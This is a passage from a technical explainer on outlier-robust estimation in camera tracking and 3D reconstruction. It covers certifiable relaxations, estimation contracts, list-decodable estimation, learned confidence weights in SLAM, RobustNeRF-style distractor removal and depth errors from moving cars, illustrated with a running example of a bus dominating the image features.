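3. Drop the requirement that X come from a single list of numbers, which is what makes the problem non-convex. Require only that X have no negative eigenvalues, and add some redundant constraints to tighten the result.
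4. Solve this *semidefinite program*, which takes polynomial time, and read an estimate x̂ off X, moving it to the nearest valid rotation or pose if necessary.

Step 3 enlarges the set of allowed solutions, so the relaxed minimum m* can't be above the true minimum p*. The loss p̂ at the extracted estimate can't be below p*. Therefore

m* ≤ p* ≤ p̂

If m* and p̂ are equal, the relaxation is *tight* and x̂ has a *certificate of optimality*, a proof that no other answer has a lower loss. If they differ, the loss of x̂ is above the lowest possible loss by at most the difference.

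The bus example can be certified by hand. With c = 3, the TLS loss at a shift of 25 is 360, all from the 40 background features. Any other shift within 3 pixels of 25 still misses all 40, and any shift further away misses all 60 bus features, so no shift has a lower loss. The estimate of 25 is therefore certifiably optimal, even though the camera's own motion produced a shift of 10.

Certificates are compatible with the hardness results, which concern the worst inputs. Carlone reports that relaxations of order 1 or 2 are often tight in practice. Yang and Carlone (2021), in *Certifiably Optimal Outlier-Robust Geometric Perception*, call an algorithm certifiable only if it solves common inputs to global optimality, at least empirically. A higher order would be safer but is rarely practical because X becomes too large. With 100 unknowns, including the switches, X has 5,151 rows at order 2 and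 about 4.6 million at order 4.

Even the order-2 relaxation is slow to solve, so fast systems use a local solver to find a candidate answer and then search only for its certificate. The redundant constraints that tighten a relaxation often allow infinitely many candidate certificates, and finding a valid one has then required solving the full semidefinite program. The method in *Following a Unique Path* (Holmes, Goudar and Barfoot, 2026) starts from the candidate answer and moves to a nearby region where the certificate is unique. On simulated problems, it was up to a thousand times faster than standard solvers.

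One of their examples closely resembles the bus. A point cloud contains two rigid copies of another cloud in different positions, one with 150 points and the other with 50. From a deliberately poor initial guess, CLIPPER settles on the 50-point copy. The certifier does not certify that result, but it does certify the 150-point copy. It can therefore detect when a solver is stuck on the smaller group, as IRLS was when it started at 25 with only 30 features on the bus. But if the 150 points were on a bus and the 50 on the street, the same calculation would certify the estimate based on the bus.

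*Implementing Robust M-Estimators with Certifiable Factor Graph Optimization* (2026) combines certificates with GNC. Many relaxations are tight only up to a certain noise level, which outliers exceed. The method therefore applies a certifiable solver to the weighted least-squares problems inside GNC, in the hope that the relaxation becomes tight again once the weights have separated inliers from outliers. The certificate covers only the weighted problem, so a solution could be certified even if GNC had given the high weights to the bus.

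### From the best score to the truth

An estimation contract connects the optimal answer to the true one. Carlone writes each inlier as

yᵢ = Aᵢᵀx° + ε, with ‖ε‖ ≤ c

where x° is the truth, ε is noise, and Aᵢ is a known matrix that describes how measurement i responds to x. The outliers can be anything, including values chosen by someone who has seen the inliers.

His simplest contract covers consensus maximisation. Let n be the number of measurements, α the fraction that are inliers, and s the smallest number of measurements that determines x. Suppose that at least (n + s)/2 measurements are inliers, and that every set of s inliers determines x uniquely. Let x̂ be an answer that maximises consensus. Then, for any whole number k from s to (2α − 1)n,

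‖x̂ − x°‖ ≤ 2c√k / σ

Here σ measures how well the kept measurements determine x. For each set of k measurements that x̂ keeps, the matrices Aᵢ are placed side by side to form one matrix. The smallest singular value of that matrix is the response to the change in x that those k measurements detect least, and σ is the smallest of these values over all the sets.

The proof is mostly counting. The true value x° fits αn measurements, so the best estimate x̂ fits at least as many. Any two sets of at least αn of the n measurements share at least (2α − 1)n members. For example, with 70 inliers among 100 features, at least 40 of the features that x̂ fits are true inliers. On each of those, x̂ and x° both predict the measurement to within c, so their predictions differ by at most 2c. Dividing by σ converts this bound on the predictions into a bound on the difference between x̂ and x°.

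For the single shift in the bus example, s = 1 and σ = √k, so the bound is 2c. If the noise never exceeds 2 pixels and at least 51 of the 100 features lie on the background, the estimated shift is off by at most 4 pixels, wherever the other features are.

In higher dimensions a majority of inliers isn't enough. Carlone fits a plane to 15 points, of which 9 are inliers and 6 lie on a different plane. Since s = 3, 9 inliers exactly meet the first condition. But 4 of them lie on the line where the planes cross, so the wrong plane fits 10 points and is chosen. The second condition fails because three points on a line do not determine a plane. In street scenes, kerbs, wires and window rows put many features on lines. *The Sharp Phase Transition of Tyler's M-Estimator for Robust Subspace Recovery* (2026) raises the same problem with guarantees for finding a low-dimensional subspace among outliers,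 where earlier theorems also ruled out such alignments.

Carlone calls this contract *a posteriori* because a program can use it only after solving the problem and obtaining a certificate. He tested the TLS version on *rotation search*, which looks for the rotation that aligns two sets of directions, as when a satellite matches observed stars to a catalogue. With 50 pairs of directions, fewer than half of them random outliers, the estimate was always within 1 degree of the truth. The bound for k = 5 was larger than 2√3 (about 3.46), a limit that follows from the length of a rotation matrix written as a vector. A larger k tightens the bound but requires a search over far more sets. Carlone got a useful bound only by telling the program which measurements were inliers, and even that bound was far above the actual error.

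### What the inliers must look like

An *a priori* contract states conditions on the data under which a particular relaxation gives a good estimate, whether or not the relaxation is tight. Carlone uses two such conditions, both about how the inliers respond to a possible error v in the estimate.

*Hypercontractivity* requires the response to be spread over many inliers. At degree 4 the condition is

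average of ‖Aᵢᵀv‖⁴ ≤ C · (average of ‖Aᵢᵀv‖²)², for every v

with C a fixed constant. If all 100 features respond equally to v, the condition holds with C = 1. If only one responds, C has to be 100. A camera that moves sideways past a distant skyline and a single nearby post is close to the second case, since only the post shifts visibly, and an outlier in its place would remove almost all the evidence of the movement.

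*Anti-concentration* requires that, for any error v, only a small fraction of the inliers fail to reveal it, meaning that Aᵢᵀv is zero for them. In rotation search, a pair of directions can't reveal an extra rotation about that direction. A set of nearly parallel directions would violate the condition because almost all of them would fail to reveal the same rotation.

The contracts also require both conditions to be *certifiable*. Roughly, this means that each inequality can be proved by rewriting it as a sum of squared polynomials, which can't be negative. The relaxation is then guaranteed to satisfy the inequality even when the relaxation is not tight.

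Carlone checked how often real and simulated data satisfy certifiable hypercontractivity. The condition held in all his simulated rotation problems with C = 6, and in all his image-stitching problems with C = 15. But the theorem that uses this condition applies only when outliers are rare. The highest outlier rate it allows is about 0.01 per cent at degree 4 and still below 0.45 per cent at degree 10.

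Certifiable anti-concentration gives a direct bound on the error, for outlier rates below one half:

‖x̂ − x°‖ ≤ M · (αη/2 + 2(1 − α)/α)

M is the largest possible length of x, and η is a number that is smaller for better-spread inliers. In ordinary rotation search, the condition held only up to about 10 per cent outliers, and only with η near 3.75. With these values and M = √3, the formula gives a bound of about 3.31. Two rotation matrices are never more than 2√2, or about 2.83, apart, so the bound excludes no rotation. When Carlone made each measurement a full set of three perpendicular directions, so that every rotation changes the measurement, the condition held for outlier rates as high as 50 per cent and for smaller η.

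Both theorems also require relaxations of order 3 or more, which are too large for current solvers at realistic problem sizes. Carlone acknowledges that the theory covers these relaxations only under strict conditions, and that no theorem explains why the order-2 relaxations used in practice perform so well.

### Random outliers and coherent ones

Much of the evidence for those order-2 relaxations comes from tests with random outliers. In one experiment, Carlone took 50 pairs of directions, replaced between 10 and 90 per cent of the observed directions with random ones, and used TLS to align the pairs. TLS was accurate almost throughout, and the relaxation stayed tight at every rate, including 90 per cent, where only 5 inliers remained.

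A rough calculation shows why 5 inliers were enough. His threshold allows a squared error of 0.0021 between unit vectors, and a random direction comes that close to a given one about once in 1,900 tries. On average, a given wrong rotation therefore agrees with about 0.02 outliers out of 45, while the true rotation agrees with all 5 inliers. Success with 90 per cent outliers shows that random errors rarely agree, but it gives no information about errors that share a cause.

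Carlone then generated all the outliers from one other rotation, as a single moving object would. TLS found the true rotation when outliers were below 50 per cent and the other rotation when they were above. The relaxation stayed tight in both cases, so above 50 per cent the wrong rotation was certified. Carlone suggests that a robot could trust certified estimates and treat uncertified ones with care. This is a sensible protection against a solver that gets stuck, but not against a moving object large enough to produce most of the measurements.

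Some theorems allow more than half of the data to be wrong, but most of those that Carlone reviews require *oblivious* outliers, whose errors do not depend on the geometry of the measurements. Features on a bus do not meet this condition, because they all follow one rigid motion and the error of each depends on where it lies. A true adversary would do more damage than the bus by also exploiting the inliers, as in the example of the second plane and the four points on the line. Carlone leaves open what the worst outliers for a perception system would look like.

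### Returning a list

Above one half, no method that returns a single answer can have a worst-case guarantee. *List-decodable estimation* returns several answers and guarantees only that at least one is near the truth. Carlone adapts an algorithm by Karmalkar, Klivans and Kothari from 2019. It needs the inlier rate α as an input and solves a relaxation of

minimise over x and ω: Σ ωᵢ², with Σ ωᵢ = αn and every kept measurement within c of its prediction

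Minimising the sum of squared weights spreads the weight over every group that could be the inliers. Suppose two separate groups of 20 features each fit a different motion. Putting weight 1 on one group gives a sum of 20, while putting weight ½ on both gives 40 × ¼ = 10. The relaxed solution therefore contains information about both motions. For each measurement i, the program extracts the estimate of x that goes with keeping i. It then draws N/α of these estimates at random, with a higher chance of drawing those whose measurements have more weight.

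If the inliers are certifiably anti-concentrated, then with probability at least

1 − (1 − α/2)^(N/α)

one entry lies within ηM of the truth. With 40 background features out of 100 and N = 10, the list has 25 entries and the probability is 99.6 per cent. Unlike RANSAC's trial count, the length of the list does not depend on the dimension of x.

This theorem also does not apply in practice. In Carlone's tests, the anti-concentration condition never held above 50 per cent outliers, where the list is necessary. He therefore built SLIDE (sparse list-decodable estimation), a variant that needs less computation but is not covered by any theorem. It uses a reduced order-2 relaxation, moves each estimate to the nearest rotation, and returns all n estimates instead of a sample.

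He ran SLIDE ten times at each outlier rate on the same rotation problems with 50 measurements, and scored the best entry in each list. When 80 per cent of the measurements came from one wrong rotation, the mean error was below 4 degrees. Scoring the best of 50 entries favours SLIDE, but the best of 50 random rotations would typically be about 37 degrees off, so luck doesn't explain the result. With a suitable group size, SLIDE recovered both rotations. In another example, where five rotations each produced a fifth of the data, it recovered all five to within 2.6 degrees.

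For a camera in traffic, this would mean recovering the motion of the street and of each vehicle together. But that last test is a single example with only ten measurements per rotation and no stray mismatches. SLIDE also took an average of 3 minutes for 50 measurements, while a camera system running at 20 frames per second has 50 milliseconds to process each frame.

Theorists have since looked for faster algorithms. *Batch List-Decodable Linear Regression via Higher Moments* (2025) notes that the running time of the early regression methods grew exponentially with 1/α, and that later work proved this unavoidable for a broad class of algorithms. Less computation is needed if the data arrive in batches, some fraction of which contain only genuine data. *List-Decodable Regression via Expander Sketching* (2025) calls that a strong assumption and constructs lightly contaminated batches itself.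 Its list is no longer than a constant times 1/α, and its running time is close to the time needed to read the data. A vision system might use small image patches as batches, because the features in a patch usually lie on one surface, though a patch at the edge of a bus would include features from two surfaces.

More accuracy can require a much longer list. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) gives a method that achieves any desired error ε, but its list can have up to exp(O(log²(1/α)/ε²)) entries. If the hidden constant were 1 and α were 0.4, the limit would be about 29 entries for ε = 0.5 and about 10³⁶ for ε = 0.1. These three papers cover regression and averages in general, so a guarantee for rotations or poses would take further work.

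### Choosing from the list

The guarantee applies only to the list, not to a program's choice of one entry from it. Choosing the entry with the most supporting data would select the bus again, so the choice needs other evidence, which can be crude. If the list contains 10 and 25 pixels and 10 is correct, a second sensor only has to give a value closer to 10, so any error below 7.5 pixels is harmless. A slow bus makes the choice harder but also less important, at least in a single frame. If the candidates are 10 and 12, the wrong choice adds an error of 2 pixels, although repeating it over hundreds of frames causes drift.

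Inertial sensors can rule out some wrong candidates. A gyroscope measures turning, so it separates candidates that imply different rotations, but it can't help if the car and the bus are both driving straight. An accelerometer responds to changes in velocity. When a bus pulls away beside a stationary car, the wrong candidate implies that the car is accelerating backwards, and the accelerometer shows that it isn't. If the bus passes at constant speed, both candidates imply zero acceleration, and choosing between them requires already knowing the car's speed. Wheel sensors supply the speed as long as the wheels don't slip.

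A map supports the candidate that aligns the images with known walls and kerbs. This assumes the map is current and the system has already located itself on it. In the building with two identical corridors, the images match both corridors on the map equally well.

The system can use history by choosing the candidate closest to the previous motion. Vehicles can't change speed instantly, so this works well as long as the previous choice was right. If the system once picks the bus's motion, the same rule makes it keep doing so, because the bus moves smoothly too.

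A program can also postpone the choice and keep several candidates until later evidence distinguishes them. Carlone notes that such trackers either keep an exponentially growing number of hypotheses or typically lose their guarantees. With two candidates per frame, 20 frames produce about a million possible histories, so the program has to discard most of them before the evidence arrives.

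## How are robust estimation ideas built into learned models?

The estimators described so far look for agreement among 100 displacements without using the appearance of the objects in the scene. A trained network can use appearance to reduce the influence of a bus even when most of the features lie on it. Developers have used learning in the weights of a geometric solver, in RANSAC, in masks that delete whole classes of object, and in the loss that trains a model.

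### Confidence weights from a network

Teed and Deng (2021), in *DROID-SLAM*, describe a camera tracker that many later systems build on. It estimates a camera pose G for each selected frame and a depth d for each point on a grid of pixels. For two overlapping frames, the current poses and depths predict where each pixel of the first frame should appear in the second. The system then repeats three steps:

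1. A recurrent network compares visual features around each predicted position p and outputs a corrected position p*, along with a confidence weight w.
2. A *bundle adjustment* layer, which refines all the poses and depths together, takes one step towards the minimum of Σ w‖p* − p(G, d)‖².
3. The new poses and depths give new predictions, and the network receives the remaining residuals as an input to the next round.

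Training sets the parameters of the network, while the camera model, the squared error and the solver are fixed. Step 2 is weighted least squares, as in IRLS, except that the weights come from a network instead of a formula applied to the residual. With 60 features on the bus and 40 on the background, equal weights give a shift of 19 pixels. If the network gives the bus features a weight of 0.05 and the background features a weight of 1, the shift is about 11.0 pixels.

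Training needs no outlier labels because the solver is differentiable, so errors in the final poses can be traced back to the weights that caused them. Teed and Deng penalise errors in the poses and in the image motion that the poses and depths imply. The network therefore learns to give moving objects less weight only to the extent that doing so reduces these errors on the training data, which came entirely from TartanAir, a synthetic dataset.

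A moving bus is a hard case for such a network because its features are easy to match, yet the network must assign those matches low confidence. The network also works locally, so it may process only a patch of the bus's side. Teed and Deng therefore average the network's internal state over the whole image and feed the average back in, since large moving objects can cause wrong correspondences.

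According to Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *DROID-SLAM in the Wild*, moving objects still destabilise the bundle adjustment. They divide each weight w by an uncertainty u that their system computes while it runs. The system takes a pixel in frame i, uses the current pose and depth to find its position in frame j, and compares the features at the two places. The features come from DINOv2, a network pretrained without labels whose outputs describe what a patch of image shows. Where a bus has moved on and uncovered a wall, the features disagree. The system then chooses u to minimise the sum of

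(1 − similarity)/(uᵢ·uⱼ) + γ·log(uᵢ + 1)

The first term raises u where the features disagree, and the second stops u from growing everywhere. A small mapping from features to u keeps the uncertainty similar across pixels that look alike. The system alternates between updating this mapping and updating the poses and depths, and runs at about 10 frames per second.

This comparison depends on the current pose, so it still has the circular problem described in the first section. If the pose estimate follows the bus, each bus pixel lands on the same part of the bus in the next frame and looks consistent, while the street pixels land in the wrong places and their uncertainty rises. A good starting pose makes this less likely. DROID-SLAM starts from a constant depth, which can cause inaccurate tracking in highly dynamic scenes, so Li and colleagues also add depths that another network predicts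 from single images.

Two newer systems modify the same weights. *SCOUT-SLAM* (2026) uses 1/u², where u is the uncertainty, and limits the result to between a small floor ε and 1. An uncertainty of 2 therefore gives a weight of 0.25, and an uncertainty of 10 gives 0.01. The floor keeps the calculation stable, but a large enough moving object, such as a bus, always retains some influence. *FLoTS-SLAM* (2026) derives its uncertainty from *optical flow*, the apparent motion of pixels between frames, and leaves the pretrained DROID-SLAM network unchanged.

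### RANSAC in the training loop

Gradient descent requires a measure of how a small change in a network's output would change the final error. RANSAC obscures this because it counts the features within a threshold of each candidate solution and picks the candidate with the highest count. A tiny shift in a feature usually leaves every count the same, and the choice between candidates switches abruptly.

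*Robustness Meets Deep Learning* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) avoids differentiating through RANSAC's choice of pixels. One network predicts optical flow, and another predicts *disparity*, the shift between the two images of a stereo pair, which gives depth. RANSAC draws 100 samples of three pixels and finds the camera motion that fits the most pixels to within 1 pixel of flow. The program then holds this set of pixels, the inliers, fixed and fits the final motion to them by least squares, which is differentiable. Training can therefore improve the flow and depth of the chosen pixels, but it can't teach the networks which pixels to choose. If most of the pixels lie on a bus, the inlier mask excludes the street from the extra training losses.

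On the first six sequences of KITTI, a driving dataset, those extra losses cut the translation error from 63.9 to 45.5 per cent on one sequence, reduced it slightly on another, and raised it by less than one percentage point on the other four.

DSAC (differentiable sample consensus), which Brachmann and colleagues introduced in 2017, makes the choice itself trainable. It selects candidate j at random, with a probability that rises with its score sⱼ:

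P(j) = exp(sⱼ) / Σ exp(sₖ)

Training lowers the expected error, Σ P(j)·errorⱼ. Suppose there are two candidate motions, 10 pixels, which is correct, and 25 pixels, with equal scores. The expected error is 7.5 pixels, and raising the first candidate's score reduces it. A scoring network can learn in this way to prefer the street's motion even when a bus has more features, if the training data include such cases and the true camera motion. Training does not change the solver that computes each candidate. Zhu and colleagues considered DSAC for their own system but expected only a marginal gain from the additional scoring network.

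*Neural-Guided RANSAC* (2019) trains a network to give each measurement a weight, and RANSAC draws measurements with probabilities proportional to these weights. Training adjusts the probabilities according to how good the resulting estimates are, so neither the solver nor the error measure has to be differentiable. A variant combines this method with DSAC and also trains the network that produces the measurements.

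Guided sampling can make RANSAC much faster. With 40 of the 100 features on the background and samples of five, plain RANSAC needs 448 trials for a 99 per cent chance of drawing at least one sample entirely from the background. If the network makes each background feature four times as likely to be drawn as a bus feature, about one sample in five comes entirely from the background, and 21 trials are enough. But the method still ranks candidates by their agreement with all the measurements, and 60 of the 100 features are on the bus. The probability of drawing at least one sample entirely from the bus is about 3 per cent in 21 trials and about 49 per cent in 448. A single such sample would produce the top-ranked candidate, so in this example extra trials undo the benefit of the network.

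### Masks for things that can move

A simpler design discards every image feature that lies on a movable type of object, such as a person or car. As Li and colleagues explain, DynaSLAM and DS-SLAM do this by adding a segmentation network to ORB-SLAM2, an older tracker that matches point features. The network labels the pixels that belong to movable objects, and the unchanged geometric estimator uses only the features outside them. The network learns to recognise each class from labelled images, but a person chooses which classes to remove.

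If buses are on the list, the program discards all 60 bus features, even though they are the majority, and returns 10 pixels. But it has no defence against a moving object that isn't on the list, such as a luggage trolley. Sabour, Vora and colleagues (2023) point out in *RobustNeRF* that class-based masks also miss shadows. If the mask covers a van but not its shadow, the shadow's edge still supplies features that move with the van.

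The mask also discards parked cars, which can turn a small minority of outliers into a majority. Suppose 80 of 100 features lie on parked cars, 8 on a building and 12 on a moving trolley. The outlier rate is 12 per cent, which any of the robust estimators could handle. After the mask removes the cars, 12 of the remaining 20 features are on the trolley, and the outlier rate is 60 per cent.

Other systems apply the rule less strictly. Li and colleagues describe Detect-SLAM, which propagates the probability that each feature is moving from one frame to the next. They also describe RoDyn-SLAM and DG-SLAM, which combine class masks with a check on how well one frame matches another after warping. This check can detect moving objects outside the listed classes, but it needs a reasonable initial estimate of the camera pose.

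### RobustNeRF and the shape of outliers

RobustNeRF handles distractors during training without needing a list of classes. It applies to *neural radiance fields* (NeRFs), networks that each store a single scene. Given a 3D position and a viewing direction, a NeRF outputs a colour and a density, and a renderer combines these along the line of sight through a pixel to predict the pixel's colour. Training adjusts the network to match its predictions to a set of photographs, normally by least squares. Each pixel is a measurement, and the unknown x is the network's parameters.

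A pedestrian who appears in a few of the photographs is a distractor. A NeRF is flexible enough to fit inliers and outliers together, unlike the single number in the bus example. Its colours can vary with the viewing direction, so it can reproduce the wall from most viewpoints and the pedestrian from one. This typically leaves a cloudy patch floating in the scene.

Sabour and colleagues found that applying a robust loss to each pixel's colour error when training a NeRF fails for many losses and settings. Midway through training, the NeRF has learned coarse shapes but not fine texture, so the pattern on a tablecloth and a toy that has moved can have equally large residuals. A loss computed separately for each pixel then gives them the same weight. With a small scale, the Geman-McClure loss suppresses both, and the network learns the pattern slowly or not at all. With a larger scale, the toy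 still affects what the network learns. Highlights on shiny surfaces make moved objects harder to identify because they also change with the viewpoint.

The shape of the errors does separate the two. Distractors usually fill connected regions, while errors in texture are thin or scattered. RobustNeRF uses this in three steps, which it repeats throughout training:

1. *Trim.* Sort the residuals and mark every pixel at or below the median as an inlier.
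2. *Smooth.* Also mark a pixel as an inlier if at least 0.5 of the pixels in the 3 by 3 block around it are inliers.
3. *Test the neighbourhood.* For each patch of 8 by 8 pixels, look at the surrounding 16 by 16 pixels. If at least 0.6 of them are inliers, keep the whole patch.

Pixels that remain outliers get a weight of zero, and the rest contribute the usual squared error. Sabour and colleagues present this as reweighted least squares with a form of trimming. Training determines only the scene model, since the thresholds and block sizes are fixed.

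A bright thread in the tablecloth might cover only one pixel. Its residual is above the median, but its eight neighbours' residuals are below it. Eight of the nine pixels (0.89) are therefore inliers, so step 2 keeps the thread pixel. A pixel in the middle of a person has a large residual, and so do all its neighbours. None of the nine is an inlier, so step 2 leaves that pixel out, and so does step 3 if the person fills the larger neighbourhood.

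Step 3 recovers coarser detail. A straight stripe four pixels wide fails step 2, because even a pixel at its edge has only three inliers among nine. But the stripe takes up only a quarter of a 16 by 16 neighbourhood, so the patch passes step 3. An isolated distractor of 10 by 10 pixels wrongly passes too, because step 2 relabels its four corners as inliers and the other 96 pixels are only 37.5 per cent of the neighbourhood. Sabour and colleagues acknowledge that very small distractors may need different block sizes.

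They measured the contribution of each step on a scene called Crab, in which a robot arm photographed toys on a table from 109 positions, with and without distractors. The score is the *peak signal-to-noise ratio* (PSNR) on clean test photographs, in decibels. Higher is better, and a gain of 10 decibels cuts the mean squared error to one tenth.

| Training on Crab | PSNR | Training steps to reach 30 |
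|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 22.97 | not reached |
| Trim only | 18.21 | not reached |
| Trim and smooth | 30.01 | 250,000 |
| All three steps | 30.75 | 70,000 |
| Ordinary training on photographs without distractors | 32.55 | 25,000 |

Trimming alone removed the distractors, but it also removed so much texture that the mean squared error was three times that of plain least squares. Adding the smoothing step cut that error by a factor of about 15. So most of the benefit came from the smoothing step's assumption about shape, and very little from the robust loss.

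On real scenes, RobustNeRF generally beat versions of the same model with ordinary losses by 1.3 to 4.7 decibels. In another test, as the share of photographs containing distractors rose, the ordinary model's score fell from 33 to 25 decibels, while RobustNeRF's stayed above 31. On clean photographs, however, RobustNeRF was slightly less accurate and slower to train, because the trim discards pixels even when nothing is wrong with them. Training one scene took nine hours on 16 specialised chips, so the method suits building maps and models afterwards, not tracking a moving car.

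The share of data trimmed also limits how many outliers the model can tolerate. In a synthetic scene where distractors covered 44 per cent of the pixels on average, marking more than half of the pixels as inliers gave worse results. Marking only 30 per cent is safer but roughly doubles the number of training steps.

The distractors in these tests mostly changed between photographs. If a van stood in the same place in most of the photographs, the NeRF would fit it easily and its pixels would have small residuals. RobustNeRF would then keep the van and reject the wall behind it in the few photographs where the wall is visible.

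### Successors that use image features

Several successors predict an uncertainty β for each pixel and minimise

r²/(2β²) + λ·log β

where r is the colour error. Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *NeRF On-the-go*, show that the best β for a given error is r/√λ. Substituting this back gives λ·log r plus a constant, which is simply another robust loss, with an IRLS weight proportional to 1/r². If β can take any value at each pixel, it therefore adds no information to the residual. A person in a grey coat in front of a grey wall has a small colour error, gets a small β and stays in the model as a cloud.

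NeRF On-the-go adds information from DINOv2 features. A small network computes the uncertainty β from these features, so it can learn to give similar uncertainty to pixels that show the same pedestrian in different photographs. Ren and colleagues train this network separately from the scene model, using differences in brightness, contrast and local pattern instead of colour alone. On a scene called Patio-High, the PSNR fell from 21.41 to 17.13 when they went back to squared colour error for training β, and to 16.70 when they trained the network and the scene model together.

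They also tested masks under favourable conditions. A person selected every distractor by hand, using the segmentation tool SAM to outline it, and they trained a NeRF on the remaining pixels. The table gives the PSNR on their six test scenes.

| Scene and amount of occlusion | RobustNeRF | Hand-selected masks | NeRF On-the-go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain, low | 17.54 | 20.20 | 20.15 |
| Fountain, low | 15.65 | 13.65 | 20.11 |
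| Corner, medium | 23.04 | 20.65 | 24.22 |
| Patio, medium | 20.39 | 20.83 | 20.78 |
| Spot, high | 20.65 | 21.08 | 23.33 |
| Patio-High, high | 20.54 | 20.13 | 21.41 |

The masks matched NeRF On-the-go on two scenes and did much worse on most of the others, even though a person had chosen which objects to mask. In a separate comparison on tabletop scenes, Ren and colleagues observed that masks had trouble with thin structures, shadows and reflections. NeRF On-the-go also has trouble with reflective surfaces such as windows and metal, because their appearance changes with viewpoint and this change resembles a distractor.

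*SpotLessSplats* (Sabour, Goli and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to *3D Gaussian splatting*, which represents a scene as a large set of soft coloured blobs and renders much faster than a NeRF. One version uses features from the image generator Stable Diffusion to divide each image into 100 connected regions with similar features, and keeps a region only if more than half of its pixels pass a RobustNeRF-style test. The other version trains a small classifier, using pixels with errors below the median as examples of inliers and pixels with errors in the top tenth as examples of outliers. The classifier judges the remaining pixels by their features.

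Gaussian splatting trains on one whole image at a time, so trimming at each image's median error would discard half the pixels of a clean image and keep some of the outliers in a crowded one. SpotLessSplats therefore sets its threshold from errors tracked over many images. It also applies its masks gradually, because the errors early in training are close to random.

The classifier version scored 22.84 on Patio-High, against 21.41 for NeRF On-the-go and 18.14 for plain Gaussian splatting. The same comparison makes RobustNeRF look much weaker than it is. Its RobustNeRF figures match those Ren and colleagues reported for a different method, NeRF-W, so RobustNeRF's Patio-High score is listed as 12.99 instead of 20.54.

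SpotLessSplats can fail to separate a distractor from a nearby static object of the same kind, so a car pulling out of a row of parked cars would probably cause problems. Its features are also too coarse for thin structures such as a balloon string.

Changes in light need separate treatment because they can affect every pixel. *WildGaussians* (2024) gives each photograph a learned code for its lighting and weather. It trains its uncertainty estimate by comparing DINOv2 features of the photograph with those of the rendered image.

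More recent work concentrates on early training, when the scene model is still poor. *DualSplat* (2026) points out that good masks and a good scene model depend on each other. It uses failed reconstructions to work out where the masks should go, because a pedestrian who appears in only a few photographs tends to leave incomplete fragments in the model. *RobustSplat++* (2025) delays the creation of new blobs so that the model has less capacity to fit distractors early on, and refines its masks from coarse to fine.

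With few photographs, the errors become an unreliable way to identify distractors. *Sparse View Distractor-Free Gaussian Splatting* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore takes the camera positions and initial 3D points from VGGT, a large pretrained geometry model, and uses VGGT's internal attention maps to match objects between images. The result depends partly on how well VGGT works when distractors are present.

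### The car that keeps pace with the camera

Depth networks can learn lasting errors from structured outliers in their training data. Such a network estimates depth from a single image, and developers often train it on video without measured depths. The network predicts the depth of each pixel, and a second network predicts the camera's motion. Together, these predictions determine where the pixel should appear in the next frame. Training reduces the colour difference between the pixel's positions in the two frames, which works only if the scene is static.

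The equation for image motion from the first section shows what happens otherwise. Suppose the camera drives straight ahead at speed v, and a car at distance Z drives in the same direction at speed s. The car's image changes according to the relative speed, v − s, but the training procedure assumes a relative speed of v. The depth that explains the images is then

Z′ = Z·v/(v − s)

For a camera at 15 metres per second and a car 20 metres ahead, the formula gives these depths:

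| Speed of the other car (m/s) | Depth that fits the images (m) |
|---|---|
| 0 (parked) | 20 |
| 12 | 100 |
| 15 | infinite |
| 15, oncoming | 10 |

A car that keeps pace with the camera stays still in the image, like a distant mountain. A robust loss can't reject its pixels, because a very large depth, though wrong, matches their colours and leaves no large residual. Cars in traffic often travel at similar speeds, so the same error recurs throughout the training data. The network can then learn that the back of a car directly ahead is very far away, and it may predict the same depth when that car has stopped.

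Monodepth2 (Godard et al., 2019) trains its depth network using a fixed rule called *auto-masking*. For each pixel, the rule compares the colour error after applying the predicted motion with the error when the pixel stays where it is. If the second error is no larger, the rule leaves the pixel out of the training loss. This excludes cars that exactly match the camera's speed, as well as whole frames from when the camera is stationary.

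Auto-masking doesn't remove the car at 12 metres per second. The car's image grows slightly from frame to frame, so a depth of 100 metres fits better than no movement, and its pixels stay in the training loss with a depth five times too large. The rule can also discard static surfaces with little texture, where moving the pixel makes no visible difference. And it gives no correct depth for the pixels it removes, so the network has to learn the depth of moving cars from other examples, such as parked cars.

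Evidence that doesn't depend on motion avoids the problem. The two images of a stereo pair show a moving car at the same instant, so the disparity gives its true distance. Zhu and colleagues trained their disparity network on such pairs. Gasperini (2024), in *Strategies Towards Reliable Scene Understanding for Autonomous Driving*, calls the depth of moving objects a systematic problem for single-camera methods and uses radar, which measures distance directly, as an additional training signal.

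## How well do learned camera trackers cope when much of the scene moves?

The weights and masks described above are useful only if they improve the estimated camera path. In *Dynamic Visual SLAM using a General 3D Prior*, Zhong, Jin and colleagues (2025) compared camera trackers on three datasets with many moving people and objects. Bonn and Wild-SLAM each show a single room, where a motion-capture system recorded the camera's true path. Bonn's eight sequences have 400 to 1,000 frames each, and most of Wild-SLAM's five have 1,000 to 2,000. Sintel comes from an animated film and has large outdoor scenes, motion blur and fast camera motion. The 14 sequences used have only 20 to 50 frames each.

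Zhong and colleagues also built one of the trackers. It follows small patches from frame to frame and runs bundle adjustment on them. A feed-forward 3D model first estimates how likely each pixel is to be moving, and the tracker takes new patches only from pixels that are probably static. The model also predicts depth, which the bundle adjustment uses as a prior.

The table gives the ATE in centimetres for single-camera systems. The first three columns of figures give results for individual Wild-SLAM sequences, and the rest give averages over whole datasets.

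| System | Moving person | Moving table 1 | Moving table 2 | Wild-SLAM | Bonn | Sintel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROID-SLAM | 0.6 | 48.0 | 95.6 | 29.90 | 4.91 | 17.5 |
| DynaSLAM | 0.4 | 1.8 | 42.1 | 9.22 | – | – |
| MegaSaM | 3.2 | 1.0 | 9.4 | 3.16 | 3.51 | – |
| WildGS-SLAM | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 0.66 | 2.36 | 18.2 |
| New system | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.42 | 2.20 | 1.9 |

DROID-SLAM copes well with the moving person, but its errors on two sequences are 48 and 96 cm, which is a tracking failure inside one room. Those two sequences make up 96 per cent of its total error on Wild-SLAM. The confidence weights it learned from synthetic data therefore protect it against only some moving objects. Zhong and colleagues do not report how much of the image each object fills, so the test can't show whether the table's size or its unfamiliarity caused the failure.

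DynaSLAM combines a class mask with a geometric check on the remaining features. It handles the first table sequence but not the second, where Zhong and colleagues say the moving objects are beyond what its detector can recognise. On one Bonn sequence, DynaSLAM's depth-camera version has an error of 23.2 cm, against 3.2 cm for ORB-SLAM2, the tracker it extends. This result shows that adding a mask can also make tracking much worse, though the paper doesn't explain why it happened here.

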